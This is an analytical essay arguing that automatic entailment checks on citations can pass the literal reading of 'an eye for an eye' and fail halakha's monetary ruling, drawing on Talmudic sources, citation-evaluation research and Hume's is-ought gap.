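# Why Textual Entailment Checks Cannot Certify That Scripture Supports a Moral Verdict

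## One verse, two opposite errors: "an eye for an eye"

An entailment check is an automatic test of whether a cited source supports a sentence. Developers use such checks mostly on factual answers, where a language model summarises articles or web pages and readers want to know that the citations are accurate. *Sacred or Synthetic* (2025), a study of how reliably language models answer religious questions, reports that many users now also look to them for religious guidance, including on points of Islamic law. When an answer cites a verse of scripture, the same kind of check can test whether the verse supports the advice.

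Religious traditions rarely derive a rule of conduct from a verse alone. Their scholars also need to know whether the verse is still in force, what its words mean in law and which cases it covers. A check that compares only the verse and the verdict leaves all of that out. It can make two opposite errors with "an eye for an eye", from the Hebrew Bible.

### Retrieval, citation, check

A retrieval system searches a collection of documents for the passages that best match a user's question, numbers them, and gives them to a language model. The model writes its answer from these passages and cites one by number in each sentence. For example, the prompt in *VeriCite* (2025), a method for making citations more reliable, requires at least one citation per sentence.

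Citations let readers verify an answer and catch invented claims, as Chen, Li and colleagues explain in *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025). A model told to cite a source for everything can still attach a barely relevant passage, and checking thousands of answers by hand is slow. Evaluators measure answers against an ideal in which every sentence has an outside source and every cited sentence reflects its source faithfully, as described in *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines* (2025). Entailment is one standard way to measure this faithfulness. At TREC, an evaluation programme for search systems, the organisers had a language model grade whether the first document cited by each answer sentence gave it full, partial or no support. Human assessors made the same kind of judgement, according to the *Overview of the TREC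 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026).

At TREC, "support" means that the document contains the information in the sentence. Religious questions need a more demanding notion. The *passage* is a piece of scripture, and the sentence that cites it is often a *verdict*, a statement of what someone must, may or must not do. A verdict issued by a religious legal tradition is a ruling. A passage *supports* a verdict within a tradition when the tradition's accepted methods lead from the passage to the verdict. An *interpretive premise* is anything outside the passage that those methods require, such as a rule of reading, an analogy or a commentator's decision. The usual entailment check has no access to these premises. It tests, roughly, whether a typical reader of the passage would infer the verdict.

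A *false pass* occurs when the check returns "entailment" but the passage does not support the verdict. A *false fail* occurs when the check returns "no entailment" but the passage does support it.

### Two answers to one question

Suppose a user asks what Jewish law requires of a man who has put out someone's eye. A retrieval system will almost certainly fetch Exodus 21:24, "eye for eye, tooth for tooth, hand for hand, foot for foot". One model cites the verse and answers that the attacker should lose an eye, while another cites it and answers that he must pay the victim compensation.

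The sentence about losing an eye is close to a paraphrase of the verse, so a check would very probably pass it. There is some doubt, because an editorial note in the Posen Library's *Bavli Bava Kamma*, which prints Christine Hayes's translation of the central Talmudic debate, describes the phrase as apparently metaphorical in Exodus and entirely literal in Leviticus 24:20. Still, most people who read the verse alone will take it literally. A check would very probably fail the sentence about compensation, because the verse does not mention money.

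Halakha, Jewish religious law, takes the opposite position. The Mishnah, the rabbinic law collection of about 200 CE, makes the attacker liable for five payments: damage, pain, medical costs, loss of livelihood and humiliation. *Mishnayos Bava Kamma Perek 8 Mishnah 1* describes how to calculate the sums. For damage, the court prices the victim as if he were a slave, before and after the injury, and the attacker pays the difference. For pain, the court estimates how much a person of similar sensitivity would accept to suffer the same thing. For lost livelihood, the attacker pays the wage of a man who guards cucumbers, because the payment for the lost limb already covers whatever better trade the victim had. The payment for humiliation depends on the standing of both people.

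The commentary printed with that text traces each payment to a verse, and "eye for eye" is the source of only the payment for damage. The payment for pain comes from "wound for wound" in the next verse, those for medical costs and lost time from Exodus 21:19, and the one for humiliation from a verse in Deuteronomy about cutting off a woman's hand, which the commentator also reads as a monetary payment. So a model that gave the whole ruling and cited only Exodus 21:24 would state the law correctly but omit the sources of four of the five payments.

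### How the rabbis get from an eye to money

The Talmud, which records later rabbis' discussions of the Mishnah, takes up the ruling at Bava Kamma 83b–84a. It begins with the objection an entailment check would flag, asking why the offender should pay when the verse has "an eye for an eye" and might mean his actual eye. The reply is a series of derivations that take almost none of their material from the verse itself.

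Leviticus 24:17–18 puts a man who strikes a human being next to a man who strikes an animal. The rabbis reason that since whoever kills another's animal pays for it, whoever injures a person pays as well. This argument depends on a second text and on a rule of reading that laws which stand side by side can share their consequences. The cited verse in Exodus contributes nothing to it. The argument also needs a limit, because the same lines of Leviticus prescribe death for killing a person, and the rabbis do not want the comparison to let a murderer pay compensation instead. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Mishpatim*, an essay from an Israeli academy of Talmudic study, notes that the law about the animal itself uses the formula "a life for a life", where only payment makes sense. That makes the monetary reading of "eye for eye" possible, though not obvious.

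Another derivation starts from Numbers 35:31, which forbids taking a ransom for the life of a murderer. The rabbis infer that the ban covers only a murderer's life, so a court may take money for a limb, even one that will never grow back. The interpretive premise is that a prohibition that singles out one case leaves the others open. Lawyers in many systems argue this way, and it is a reasonable way to read a careful legislator, but a typical reader of Numbers would not conclude anything about eyes. Taken strictly, the inference shows only that a court *may* accept money, not that the attacker *must* pay it or that the victim must be content with it. Yeshivat Har Etzion derives the obligation from a further premise, that once the law offers a choice between maiming and payment, the command to "choose life" in Deuteronomy 30:19 obliges the offender to choose payment.

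Rabbi Shimon ben Yohai argues for a monetary penalty by imagining a blind man who blinds someone else. The court cannot take sight from a man who has none, yet Leviticus 24:22 demands "one manner of law" for everyone, so the penalty must be money, which anybody can bear. The sages reject this argument in Hadran's *Bava Kamma 84*, a translated Talmud page on a study site. They answer that a court carries out the penalty where it can, and where it cannot, the offender goes free. They point to a killer who is himself dying of a fatal wound, whose case does not cancel the penalty for other murderers. Rabbi Dostai ben Yehuda's version, about eyes of different sizes, had already been rejected on similar grounds, since courts execute small men for killing large ones.

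By Hadran's count, the Talmud rejects five of the proposed derivations on this page, but the rejections do not change the ruling. A model could therefore reach the correct verdict by an argument the Talmud rejects, and a check that looked only at the verdict and the verse could not detect that.

The last derivation, by the Babylonian sage Rav Ashi, depends on the Hebrew word *tachat*, the "for" in "eye for eye". The same word occurs in the law of a goring ox, whose owner pays "an ox for an ox", which suggests that "eye for eye" also means payment. But *tachat* also occurs one verse earlier in "a life for a life", where the offender really dies. The sages reply that one should learn damages from damages and not from death. By the same reasoning, though, one should learn about people from people and not from cattle. Rav Ashi therefore gives up the ox and moves to Deuteronomy 22:29, where a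 man who rapes a young woman pays her father fifty shekels *tachat*, "for", having afflicted her. That verse concerns an injury to a person, and the payment is in silver.

Here the cited verse finally supplies something, but only one preposition. The method also needs two premises from outside the verse, that a shared word can carry a legal consequence from one law to another and that the similarity between cases decides which of several laws to consult. Without the second premise, the method gives opposite answers depending on which law one consults.

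### Rabbi Eliezer's actual eye

On the same page, one early sage, Rabbi Eliezer, contradicts the others by saying that "an eye for an eye" means an actual eye. The anonymous voice of the Talmud asks how he could mean this when all these other sages taught otherwise. Rabba suggests that he meant only that the court should not price the victim as a slave, but Abaye objects that a free man has no market price. Rav Ashi then proposes that Rabbi Eliezer meant the court should value the attacker's eye, not the victim's, which would leave him disagreeing only about the size of the payment.

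It is doubtful that the historical Rabbi Eliezer meant that. *An Eye for an Eye*, a survey of the commentators on the AlHaTorah site, notes that in three manuscripts of the Mekhilta, an early rabbinic commentary on Exodus, he appears to hold the literal view for deliberate injury. Some early printed editions have "money" where the manuscripts have "actual", perhaps because of Rav Ashi's reinterpretation. The survey also lists Philo of Alexandria and a Jewish sect called the Boethusians among the literal readers, and the historian Josephus says the attacker loses the limb unless the victim agrees to take money.

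So the model that answered "the attacker should lose an eye" did not misread the Hebrew Bible in some absurd way. It gave a verdict that some Jews once drew from the verse and that the Karaites, who reject the rabbis' oral law, went on defending. This is why support has to be support *for a given tradition*. The user asked about halakha, and in halakha the question is closed. Maimonides, the twelfth-century codifier, writes in *The Laws of Injury and Damages* that one should not take the parallel verse in Leviticus literally: the offender deserves to lose the limb, and therefore pays. (Medieval authorities did allow courts to cut off the hand of a habitually violent man, but Yeshivat Har Etzion treats those decisions as exceptional measures, outside the general law.)

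Maimonides offers his own derivation of payment, from "a blow for a blow" and the nearby rule that a man who strikes another pays for his lost time and his cure. But he rests the ruling on tradition, writing that Moses passed the interpretation down from Sinai and that every Jewish court since Joshua's has ruled accordingly. The medieval commentaries collected on Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts, also argue for payment but rely on tradition. Abraham ibn Ezra retells a debate in which Saadia Gaon, a leading rabbinic authority of the tenth century, defends payment against a Karaite, Ben Zuta. When Ben Zuta objects that a poor attacker could not pay, Saadia answers that a poor man may become rich, but a blind man can never pay with an eye. The Talmud had already rejected this argument about a blind attacker. Ibn Ezra himself concludes that nobody can fully explain a commandment of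 the Torah without the words of the sages. A century later, Nahmanides argues that an attacker who had already lost his eye could hardly owe medical costs as well, then admits that a literalist could reserve maiming for permanent injuries and payment for wounds that heal. He ends by appealing to tradition, which he holds to be true everywhere.

So no reader could work out the most important premise from the verse, or even from the whole Torah. *FaithfulBench* (2026), a test of whether AI advice upholds or undermines the user's faith, faced a broader form of this problem in choosing a text to anchor its Jewish questions. It rejected the standard law code, the Shulhan Arukh, partly because no single legal text could give an accurate verdict without its commentaries and rabbis' written answers to legal questions. That objection applies even more strongly to a single verse of Exodus.

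### Four outcomes

The check can pass or fail whether or not the passage supports the verdict, and the injury laws provide an example of each of the four combinations. The check results below are predictions based on the wording, not measurements.

| | Halakha supports the verdict | Halakha does not support the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **Check passes** | "The attacker must pay for the victim's cure", citing Exodus 21:19 | False pass: "The attacker should lose an eye", citing Exodus 21:24 |
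| **Check fails** | False fail: "The attacker must pay compensation", citing Exodus 21:24 | "The attacker should die for blinding someone", citing Exodus 21:24 |

The ruling on the cure happens to follow the wording. The verse requires the attacker to have his victim "thoroughly healed", and under halakha he must pay for the treatment.

To *certify* a citation is to guarantee, in each case, that if it passes the check, the passage supports the verdict. A single false pass, on any passage and verdict, breaks that guarantee. A check that was wrong about Exodus 21:24 but right about most other verses would still be worth running. But the check returns "entailment" for both the cure and the lost eye, and a person who sees only that word cannot tell whether the pass is false without already knowing the halakha. A developer who used the check to filter the two answers would delete the one that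 states the law and publish the penalty the rabbis rejected.

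## What an entailment check computes, and how reliably

After that result, a developer might want a check that keeps the sentence about compensation and deletes the one about the lost eye. Whether a better entailment check would do this depends on what such checks measure. Entailment is defined by what people usually infer from a text, not by what the text proves. The definition comes from a series of competitions that language researchers held in the 2000s.

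### What a typical reader would infer

In logic, one sentence entails another if the second is true in every possible situation where the first is true. The organisers of the Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE) competitions used a looser definition. Their instructions to annotators for the second competition, reprinted in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (Poliak, 2020), state that a text t entails a hypothesis h if "typically, a human reading t would infer that h is most likely true".

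One pair from the challenges shows how far this is from logical entailment. The text says that a team conducted 60,643 interviews with adults in 14 countries, and the hypothesis says that the team interviewed more than 60,000 adults. Annotators labelled the pair as entailment, although the hypothesis doesn't strictly follow. If the team interviewed a thousand people twice, it spoke to only 59,643 adults. Under the RTE definition, that possibility doesn't rule out entailment, because almost nobody reads the sentence that way. In another pair, the question was whether a man with an office in Century City works there. The organisers decided that the entailment held because they considered it very unlikely that he never goes to his office.

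The definition also lets the reader use common background knowledge, for example that a company has a chief executive or that a country's president is one of its citizens. But a hypothesis can be true, and even well known, without the text entailing it. "Boris Becker is a former professional tennis player for Germany" does not entail "Boris Becker is a Wimbledon champion", although Becker won the title three times.

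By this standard, Exodus 21:24 very probably entails that the attacker should lose an eye, because far fewer people know the rabbis' rules of reading than who won Wimbledon. Some linguists objected to calling such a loose relation "entailment", and Poliak would prefer "textual inference" if the field could start again. The name matters because a user who reads that a verse "entails" a verdict may well take this as something close to a proof.

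Natural-language inference (NLI) is a newer name for the same task, usually with three labels: entailment, contradiction and neutral. Models learn it from large collections of labelled pairs. To build one of the best known, the Stanford NLI dataset, crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote one sentence that followed from it, one that might be true and one that conflicted with it. For a caption about a woman talking on the phone next to a dog, "A woman is on the phone" is an entailment, "A woman is walking her dog" is neutral and "A woman is sleeping" is a contradiction. Several other workers then labelled each pair in the test data, and the majority label was used.

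Models trained on such data can learn to predict the label without comparing the two sentences. In an experiment that Poliak recounts, a model that saw only the second sentence of each pair, not the caption, scored about twice as well as one that always guessed the most common label. It could do this because the workers' wording contained clues to the label. A majority label also hides disagreement between readers, so some researchers want models to predict the full distribution of human answers.

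### "According to the passage"

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed a related definition, Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), which evaluators usually start from when they check citations. When a system produces a sentence s and cites a source P, s is attributable to P if a "generic hearer" would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the statement "According to P, s".

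Their running example is a conversation about George Harrison's first solo album. The system answers "he was 25 years old", which is unclear on its own, so the annotator first expands it to "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released". The source gives Harrison's birth date as February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968. A hearer who calculates his age from these dates will accept the sentence, although the source doesn't state his age at the time.

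This expansion matters for verdicts. If the user has asked about halakha, "the attacker should lose an eye" expands to "under halakha, the attacker should lose an eye". A strict hearer might refuse to say "According to Exodus 21:24, under halakha the attacker should lose an eye" because the verse does not mention halakha, but would then also have to refuse the correct ruling about compensation and nearly every other ruling that cites a verse. Many automatic checks skip the expansion and compare the source with the unexpanded sentence.

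Rashkin and colleagues deliberately do not judge whether s is true. They treat the source as a reference and leave its quality to other measures. *Attributed Question Answering* (Bohnet, Tran and colleagues, 2022) considers this an advantage, because factuality is hard to judge except for the simplest questions, and a user who can see the source can decide how far to trust it. This approach is sensible for an encyclopedia article but works less well for a verse, since a user may trust Exodus completely and still not know what a rabbinical court would order.

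The generic hearer is an idealisation, as Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge. Their study used nine paid annotators in Hyderabad, with five judging each example. The annotators first decided whether they could understand the sentence without the source, then whether the source fully supported it, applying the "according to" test strictly and adding no assumptions of their own. Some cases are difficult even under those instructions. Suppose a source gives the running times of *The Fellowship of the Ring*, *The Two Towers* and *The Return of the King* as 178, 179 and 201 minutes. Verifying the sentence "The full run-time of 'The Lord of the Rings' trilogy is 558 minutes" requires only addition and the knowledge that these three films make up the trilogy. That knowledge varies from person to person, so judgements can vary too.

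The instructions also let annotators skip an example if they flagged its source as hard to understand without expert knowledge. This is reasonable for measuring a summariser of news articles. But a legal verse with a long history of commentary can look easy, so an annotator who reads "eye for eye" has no reason to flag it.

The automatic version of the human test replaces the annotator with an NLI model. The model takes the source as the text and the system's sentence as the hypothesis, and outputs 1 for entailment and 0 otherwise. A system's score is the share of its answers that receive a 1. Bohnet and colleagues used this method, called AutoAIS, to compare question-answering systems during development, but kept human ratings as the standard for final results.

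### Citation recall and precision

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to answers of several sentences, each with its own citations. Its benchmark, ALCE, divides sources into 100-word passages and allows at most three citations per sentence. It tests entailment with TRUE, an NLI model trained on six datasets, including the Stanford photo captions.

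Write $s_i$ for the i-th sentence of an answer, $C_i$ for the set of passages it cites, and $\phi(\text{text}, \text{hypothesis})$ for the output of the NLI model, 1 or 0. Citation recall measures whether a sentence's citations, joined into one text, entail it:

$$\text{recall}(s_i) = 1 \ \text{ if } C_i \neq \varnothing \text{ and } \phi(\text{concat}(C_i), s_i) = 1, \ \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

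The answer's recall is the average over its sentences. Citation precision is meant to detect padding. A citation $c$ in $C_i$ is irrelevant if it does not entail the sentence by itself and the sentence's other citations entail it without $c$:

$$\phi(c, s_i) = 0 \ \text{ and } \ \phi(\text{concat}(C_i \setminus \{c\}), s_i) = 1.$$

A citation scores 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. Otherwise it scores 0. The answer's precision is the average score of its citations.

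For example, an answer about the injury laws might have two sentences. The first, "A man who injures another in a fight must pay for the victim's lost time and cure," cites passage A, Exodus 21:18–19. The second, "If he puts out an eye, he must pay the victim compensation," cites passage B, Exodus 21:24, and passage C, the Mishnah's list of the five payments. The values of $\phi$ below are predictions from the wording, not outputs of TRUE.

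Passage A states both duties in the first sentence, so that sentence has a recall of 1. Passages B and C together entail the second sentence, because C says that the attacker pays for damage. The answer's recall is (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Precision takes one more step:

| Citation | Entails its sentence alone? | Do the sentence's other citations entail it? | Irrelevant? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (Exodus 21:18–19) | Yes | There are none | No | 1 |
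| B (Exodus 21:24) | No | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| C (Mishnah) | Yes | No | No | 1 |

The answer's precision is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. The formula counts "eye for eye" as unnecessary, even though the rabbis derive the payment from that verse.

Suppose the model drops passage C and cites only scripture. The second sentence then has a recall of 0, so the answer's recall falls to (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. The answer's precision is also 0.5, because a citation scores 0 when its sentence has a recall of 0. If the model changes the second sentence to "If he puts out an eye, he must lose an eye" and still cites only Exodus 21:24, both scores rise to 1, even though halakha rejects that penalty and the original sentence stated the actual law.

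Gao and colleagues compared their automatic scores with the judgments of crowd workers, who assessed citations in answers to 100 questions from two datasets. The recall score matched the workers' judgments on 85.1% of sentences. It identified 82.3% of the sentences with insufficient citations, and 84.2% of the sentences it flagged did have insufficient citations. The precision score was less reliable. It matched the workers' judgments 77.6% of the time, and about a third of the citations it marked irrelevant were relevant. Gao and colleagues attribute this mainly to partial support. If one passage supports half of a sentence and the other citations support all of it, $\phi$ cannot record the passage's contribution because it can only be 0 or 1.

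ALCE's designers also tested whether its citation scores could be gamed. An "answer" that only copied the best-matching passage and cited it scored 99.4% on both recall and precision. ALCE catches this trick by separately measuring fluency and correctness, which it checks against a known correct answer, and its designers never presented the citation scores as sufficient alone. Someone who used only those scores on religious questions would give almost full marks to a model that answered every question by reciting a verse and citing it.

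Another of their experiments is relevant to developers who use a check as a filter. ChatGPT wrote four answers to each question, and the program kept the one with the highest automatic recall. On the dataset of ambiguous factual questions, the automatic score rose by 8.6 points, from 75.3 to 83.9, but the human score rose by only 4.6, from 74.7 to 79.3. Part of the automatic gain came from choosing answers that the NLI model scored higher than people did.

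### Language models as judges

Evaluators increasingly use a general language model with written instructions to check entailment. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) surveys 17 benchmarks for long research reports and examines ScholarQA-CS2 closely. Its judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads a section of a report, lists the claims and matches each to its citations. It then judges whether the citations fully support the claim and which of them contribute. Recall is again the share of claims that are fully supported. Precision counts citations that give full or partial support, which fixes the gap in ALCE's formula.

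The instructions for an entailment check can be very short. In *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 read a question, a claim and the evidence, and return one number between 0 and 1. The prompt told it to give 1 only if the evidence directly supported every factual element of the claim, to give 0.5 if it was truly unsure, and not to explain its answer.

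Such a judge can handle partial support, longer arguments and unusual wording better than a small NLI model. But the question in the prompt is still the one the Hyderabad annotators answered, which is whether this evidence supports this claim.

### Error rates on ordinary text

Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, tested five automatic evaluators on 11 collections of human-labelled claims, which they divided into 14 datasets. The material included news summaries, meeting summaries, Wikipedia sentences and answers to general questions. Two evaluators were OpenAI models and three were smaller MiniCheck models, which specialise in checking claims against documents. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims an evaluator accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects.

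The two best evaluators often flagged different claims, even though their average scores were close, at 77.4% for the specialist model Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B and 76.2% for GPT-4 Turbo. On five of the 14 datasets, they agreed on fewer than half of the claims that either one flagged. On a dataset of summaries of media interviews, where all five evaluators scored between 68% and 72%, GPT-4 Turbo understated the room for improvement by 12.3 percentage points and another evaluator overstated it by 11.2. A developer who switched evaluators would delete different sentences and might judge the system differently.

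Godbole and Jia also found that evaluators rely on wording shared between the claim and the document. The researchers measured this overlap as the fraction of word pairs in the claim that also occur in the document. In summaries and long answers, evaluators detected only about half of the unsupported claims that copied most of their wording from the document. They also tended to reject supported claims that were worded differently from the document.

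This would distort the scores of the two verdicts on the lost eye in opposite directions. "The penalty is eye for eye" contains five pairs of neighbouring words, and two of them, "eye for" and "for eye", occur in Exodus 21:24, so the overlap is 40%. "The attacker must pay compensation" has an overlap of zero. An evaluator that only matched words would therefore score the first verdict higher, which is the same wrong answer a typical reader would choose. Nobody could tell from that result alone whether the evaluator had processed the verse's meaning or only compared its words.

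Long documents also make these checks less reliable. Some evaluators can read only a short stretch of text, so they cut a long document into pieces and accept a claim if any one piece supports it. A claim that combines facts from two distant pages may then be rejected because no single piece supports it. When Godbole and Jia made their best evaluator work this way, more than a tenth of the claims whose wording was spread across pieces went from accepted to rejected on eight of the 11 datasets where they could test this.

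An evaluator that works well on one kind of text can fail on another. Ding and colleagues compared eight automatic scorers on 1,610 examples from four datasets of answers that people had labeled for support. They used AUROC, the probability that a scorer ranks a random supported claim above a random unsupported one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A standard NLI model scored 0.90 on short factual claims, the best of the eight, but only 0.53 on long explanatory answers. BERTScore, which compares the similarity of words in context and does not test inference, scored 0.69 on the short claims and 0.91 on the long answers.

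This failure was specific to one model. On the same long answers, an NLI model with different training scored 0.72 and a MiniCheck model scored 0.85. Long answers do not fully explain the failure either, because the failing model came first, at 0.80, on another set of long answers whose evidence averaged 103 words, compared with 321 where it failed. This fits the idea that the model struggles to combine many sentences, though the paper does not call evidence length the cause. If length is the problem, a check on a single verse may avoid it, but the lost eye results from reading a short verse accurately.

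Ding and colleagues also tried choosing a scorer by its average on three of the datasets and using it on the fourth. On average, the chosen scorer fell 0.17 AUROC short of the best one. They conclude that evaluators need human labels from the target material before they trust a scorer. The Claude judge was steadier, with scores from 0.73 to 0.92, but it cost about a hundred times as much and returned no usable score for 72 of 480 items.

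A second model may not catch the first one's mistakes, because both can make the same ones. In the same study, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 each labelled 160 examples. They agreed closely with each other, with a kappa of 0.83 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but their agreement with human labels was only about 0.47. On one dataset, the two models' agreement reached 0.90, while both diverged from the human annotators.

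Model judges also tend to accept claims that people reject. Hwang and colleagues recruited 15 researchers in AI and language processing to assess 80 claims from research reports against excerpts from the cited sources. The researchers and the model judge agreed 69% of the time on whether a claim had full support. In 85% of the disagreements, the judge accepted a claim that the researcher rejected, so it approved about a quarter of all the claims against the researchers' opinion. Some of the disagreement came from one system whose claims the researchers found confusing, and agreement rose to 75% without it.

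The reader's expertise seems to matter too. In another part of the study, experts compared reports on citation recall, and the judge's verdicts matched theirs 63% of the time when the questions lay near their field. When the experts wrote the questions themselves, on topics they knew well, agreement fell to 53%. The authors suggest that people who know a literature well have more specific expectations of what counts as adequate support. This is weak evidence, because there were only five experts and the two groups of questions differed, but it suggests that a judge tuned to general readers may not satisfy specialists.

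Entailment checks also make the opposite error, rejecting claims that have support. Specialists in many fields wrote the questions and assessed the answers in ExpertQA, a 2023 dataset that remains one of the hardest tests for automatic checks. Godbole and Jia report that GPT-4 Turbo accepted only 68% of its supported claims. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B did worse on supported claims and better on unsupported ones, with rates almost the reverse of GPT-4 Turbo's. None of the eight scorers that Ding and colleagues tested on ExpertQA exceeded 0.62 AUROC, while the Claude judge reached 0.73.

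Unstated knowledge plausibly explains some of these rejections. A specialist knows a great deal that a source does not mention, and so may judge a claim supported when a check rejects it, as a film enthusiast does with the three running times. The error rates alone do not show how many rejections arise this way and how many come from unfamiliar wording or a vague claim.

### What a perfect check would still get wrong

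A check that agreed with careful annotators on every pair of texts would avoid many of the errors above. It would notice a single altered word in a copied sentence, accept a fair paraphrase, combine evidence from distant pages and be less lenient than current judges. There is no obvious barrier to building one. The OpenAI evaluators in Godbole and Jia's study date from early 2024, and stronger models have since replaced them, so their error rates are a poor guide to the best check available now. Statistical methods can also put an upper limit on a given checker's average error rate, but this does not guarantee that the checker is right about any particular citation.

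A perfect check would still pass "the attacker should lose an eye" as supported by Exodus 21:24, because annotators who follow the RTE instructions would pass it. A weak check might fail that sentence by accident. A perfect check would also always fail the sentence about compensation, because the AIS instructions forbid annotators to add the assumptions that lead from the verse to the payment. Neither result counts as an error in ordinary evaluation, because each is the label that the check's definition requires.

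The decision to leave truth aside has a similar effect. "According to the 1950 bylaw, parking is free on Sundays" can accurately report a bylaw that the council repealed decades ago. Even a perfect check that compares the sentence with the bylaw should pass it. That is the right result for a historical question, but a driver who relies on it could get a ticket. A moral verdict is about what someone should do now, so it also depends on whether the rule is still in force, and the rule's wording often doesn't settle that.

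The line between the two kinds of error is not always sharp, because it depends on what counts as common knowledge. In a community where every child learns that "eye for eye" means money, that reading is common knowledge, and a reader might say "According to Exodus, the attacker must pay". The RTE definition does not specify whose common knowledge the typical reader has, so in practice the people who label the data decide. For the datasets behind TRUE, these were largely crowd workers reading material such as photo captions.

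An entailment check could use labels from trained halakhists instead of typical readers. It would then measure something much closer to support, but it would need data that ordinary NLI collections do not contain. It would also no longer test what the passage conveys to a reader who lacks the halakhists' premises.

Using a large language model as the judge complicates this further, because its training data may include the Talmud. Asked whether Exodus 21:24 supports the verdict that someone who blinds another person should lose an eye, the model might answer no because of the rabbinic ruling. That answer would be right about halakha but based on knowledge outside the evidence, and a comparison with ordinary annotators' labels would count it as a mistake. A developer who tuned the judge to match those labels more closely would be training it to accept the verdict that halakha rejects.

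## From a recorded command to an obligation

A philosopher might explain more briefly why a perfect check would still go wrong. A verdict is about what someone ought to do, and the wording of a verse is a fact about a book. Since David Hume, many philosophers have held that no "ought" follows from an "is". If they are right, no fact about a verse could entail a verdict, and the problem with "eye for eye" would be one example of a general truth about ethics.

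Hume's gap affects every answer that moves from a citation to an instruction. But it cannot explain the two errors, because it applies equally to the verdict that halakha accepts and the one it rejects.

### Hume's gap and Prior's counterexample

In "Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason", a section of his *Treatise* (1739), Hume complains that writers on morality begin by proving that God exists or making observations about human affairs, then slip without notice from "is" to "ought". He cannot see how the relation expressed by "ought" could be "a deduction from others, which are entirely different from it". Later philosophers turned this into Hume's law, which holds that purely descriptive premises never entail a normative conclusion.

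In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior showed that the law fails in this simple form. Pigden (2025), in a review of *Barriers to Entailment*, presents the argument as a dilemma. It starts from a harmless inference:

1. Tea is a common drink in England.
2. Therefore, either tea is a common drink in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

The inference is valid, because "A" always entails "A or B". If sentence 2 is normative, then a normative conclusion has followed from a fact about tea. Suppose instead that it is not normative. Then it can serve as a non-normative premise in a second argument:

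1. Tea is not a common drink in England.
2. Either tea is a common drink in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.
3. Therefore, all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

This argument is also valid, and its conclusion is certainly normative. So however we classify the "either/or" sentence, one of the two arguments is a counterexample to the law.

The same trick works with scripture. "Exodus contains the words 'eye for eye'" entails "either Exodus contains those words or the attacker ought to lose an eye". Nobody could reach a verdict this way, because someone who accepts the second sentence only for its first half has learned nothing about the attacker. Pigden's own earlier repair of Hume's law relies on a similar observation. The first tea argument stays valid if the clause about shooting New Zealanders is replaced with "all New Zealanders are hedgehogs", so its validity doesn't depend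 on the moral words.

### Russell's barrier

Gillian Russell defends Hume's law in *Barriers to Entailment* (2023) by redefining "normative". On her definition, a sentence is normative if its truth depends on the standards of conduct, whatever words it contains. Her earlier article, *How to Prove Hume's Law*, proves the law for a simple logic of obligation. A model in this logic consists of a set of possible worlds, one of them actual, and a non-empty subset of "superb" worlds, where everything is as it ought to be. The sentence $Op$, "it ought to be that p", is true in the model if p holds in every superb world.

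Now keep all the facts in the model and change only which worlds count as superb. Russell calls this an S-shift. A sentence is normative if there is some model in which it is true and an S-shift of that model in which it is false. A set of premises is descriptive if no S-shift can ever do this to it. The theorem then reads:

> If the premises $\Gamma$ are descriptive and the conclusion $\varphi$ is normative, then $\Gamma$ does not entail $\varphi$, *unless* $\varphi$ is true in every S-shift of every model of $\Gamma$.

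If the "unless" condition fails, some model makes the premises true and has an S-shift that makes the conclusion false. The premises are descriptive, so they stay true after the shift. The shifted model therefore has true premises and a false conclusion, so the premises do not entail the conclusion.

For example, a model might have two worlds, with Exodus containing the words "eye for eye" in both. The attacker loses an eye in the first world and pays compensation in the second. If only the first world is superb, "the attacker ought to lose an eye" is true. If only the second is superb, that sentence is false, although Exodus contains the same words. So the fact that Exodus contains those words does not entail that the attacker ought to lose an eye. It does not entail that he ought to pay compensation either, because that verdict is false if only the first world is superb.

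Prior's first argument falls under the "unless" condition. Wherever tea is a common drink in England, the "either/or" sentence is true no matter which worlds are superb. His second argument is not a counterexample either, because its premises are not descriptive. In a model where the English rarely drink tea and the "either/or" sentence is true because of its second half, an S-shift can make that half false, which makes the "either/or" premise false.

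The condition also allows for the principle that "ought" implies "can". Something impossible holds in no world, and so in no superb world, so it is not true that it ought to hold. A fact about inability can therefore show that there is no duty. Rabbi Shimon ben Yohai's argument about the blind attacker begins with such a fact, but it shows only that a court has no duty to take the attacker's sight, not that he must pay.

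For descriptive premises, the "unless" condition holds in exactly the cases where the entailment holds, so the theorem excludes no valid argument. It is useful because it identifies what every exception requires. The facts must fix the conclusion under any standards of conduct, and the wording of a book does not do that for a verdict about compensation. Russell also proves parallel results for other barriers, such as the one between premises about the past and conclusions about the future. Pigden points out that these parallels remove one motive for resisting Hume's law. Nobody concludes from the barrier between past and future that claims about the future are neither true nor false, and the barrier between "is" and "ought" gives no better reason to say this about moral claims.

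Hume's gap does not account for the false pass. The gap exists between Exodus 21:24 and the verdict that the offender should lose an eye, but it also exists between Exodus 21:19 and the duty to pay for a victim's cure, which the verse does support under halakha. One normative premise closes it in both cases: people ought to do whatever the Torah requires of them. The remaining question is then what the Torah requires. The gap also concerns logical entailment, and a typical reader infers "he must pay for the cure" from "he shall cause him to be thoroughly healed" without noticing it.

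### Four statements that sound alike

Readers easily move from a recorded command to an obligation because scripture contains orders as well as descriptions, and an order already sounds like an "ought". But that a book contains an order is still a fact about the book. In the Book of Job, Job's wife tells him to curse God and die, which is as clear a command as any in Exodus, yet no religious tradition treats it as a duty.

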